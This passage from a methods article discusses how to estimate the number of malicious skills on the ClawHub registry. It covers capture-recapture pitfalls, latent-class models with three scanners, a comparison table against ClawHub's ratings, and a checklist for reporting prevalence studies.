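Some malicious uploads are easy for every detector and others are hard for all of them, which makes the estimated total too low. Suppose there are 100, half easy and half hard, and each of two detectors catches 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each then finds 50, with 41 in common, so the estimate is 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61, instead of 100.

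Detectors that specialise in different attacks make the estimate too high. If an antivirus program and an instruction scanner each confirm 30 malicious skills and have one in common, the formula gives a total of 900. With two in common, it gives 450. Researchers should avoid the method when the overlap is small, because a single skill can halve the estimate.

Capture-recapture would work better on lists of confirmed malicious uploads from separate teams. Koi found 341 malicious skills on ClawHub and Snyk found 76, at almost the same time. If 60 of Snyk's had also been on Koi's list, the estimated total would be about 430. Most of the skills in that outbreak were copies, which both teams would have found easily, so 430 would probably be too low. It would still give registry staff some idea of how many were still undetected.

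### Models that need no confirmed list

*Latent-class models* allow for false positives without anyone having to review an upload. They assume that every upload belongs to one of two hidden groups and that each scanner flags a fixed share of each group. A computer then searches for the group sizes and flag rates that best explain which uploads each scanner flagged. Dawid and Skene published such a method in 1979 for medical records on which clinicians disagreed, and Hui and Walter published another in 1980 for two diagnostic tests used on two populations.

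The data must contain at least as many separate figures as there are unknowns. Two scanners on one registry provide three figures, which are the shares of uploads flagged by both, by only the first and by only the second. But there are five unknowns, namely the malicious share and each scanner's recall and false-positive rate. Hui and Walter's method would run the same scanners on a second registry with a different malicious share. This gives six figures and six unknowns, but only if each scanner has the same recall and false-positive rate on both registries. Three scanners on one registry give seven figures and seven unknowns.

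ClawHub has three scanners, so Koc and colleagues' data are just enough to solve the equations. The table compares the solution's two hidden groups with ClawHub's own ratings.

| Group | Share of registry | VirusTotal flags | Static analysis flags | SkillSpector flags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden group flagged more often | 38.2% | 13.4% | 16.9% | 80.2% |
| Rated suspicious by ClawHub | 37.8% | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% |
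| Hidden group flagged less often | 61.8% | 4.3% | 0.2% | 29.3% |
| Rated clean by ClawHub | 61.9% | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% |

The first hidden group closely resembles the skills that ClawHub rates suspicious, not the ones it rates malicious, so treating it as the malicious group would wrongly give a count of about 25,800 malicious skills. The model separates skills along the clearest division in their flags, and nothing in the data connects that division to malice. The 206 skills rated malicious are far too few to show up as one of only two groups.

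These models also assume that the scanners' flags are independent within each group, which is doubtful for skills. An ordinary skill that installs software may trigger both static analysis and SkillSpector for the same reason, and the model will count the shared false alarm as evidence that the skill is malicious.

Koc and colleagues suggest combining the scanners in a similar model to help decide which skills need review. They also propose having people label some of the skills, with extra weight on those the scanners disagree about. If they record each skill's chance of being selected, researchers could use the labels both to check such a model and to do a two-stage audit.

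### A checklist for prevalence studies

A study that reported the following would let readers judge its estimate and recalculate it under other assumptions.

| What to report | Details |
| --- | --- |
| Definition | What counts as malicious, with separate totals for dual-use tools, demonstrations and disputed cases |
| Population | The registry, the dates of collection, the number of uploads listed and the number retrieved |
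| Unit | Whether the count is of files, uploads, repositories, publishers or campaigns, and how the study treated copies |
| Scanner | Its version and settings, the files it read, and the alert level that counted as a flag |
| Sampling | The size of each stratum, how many uploads reviewers read in it, and how the study chose them |
| Unflagged uploads | The result of the random sample, or an upper limit if it was clean |
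| Reviewers | How many there were, whether they saw the scanner's verdict, how often they agreed, and on exactly which set |
| Uncertainty | An interval that allows for sampling, reviewers' mistakes and many uploads from one publisher |
| Largest publisher | The rate with and without it |
| Removals | Whether the rate covers uploads online on one day or all new uploads in a period, and the date and reason for each takedown |
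| Data | A hash and verdict for every reviewed upload, including the ones judged harmless |
| Interests | Whether the researchers sell or are introducing the scanner they used |
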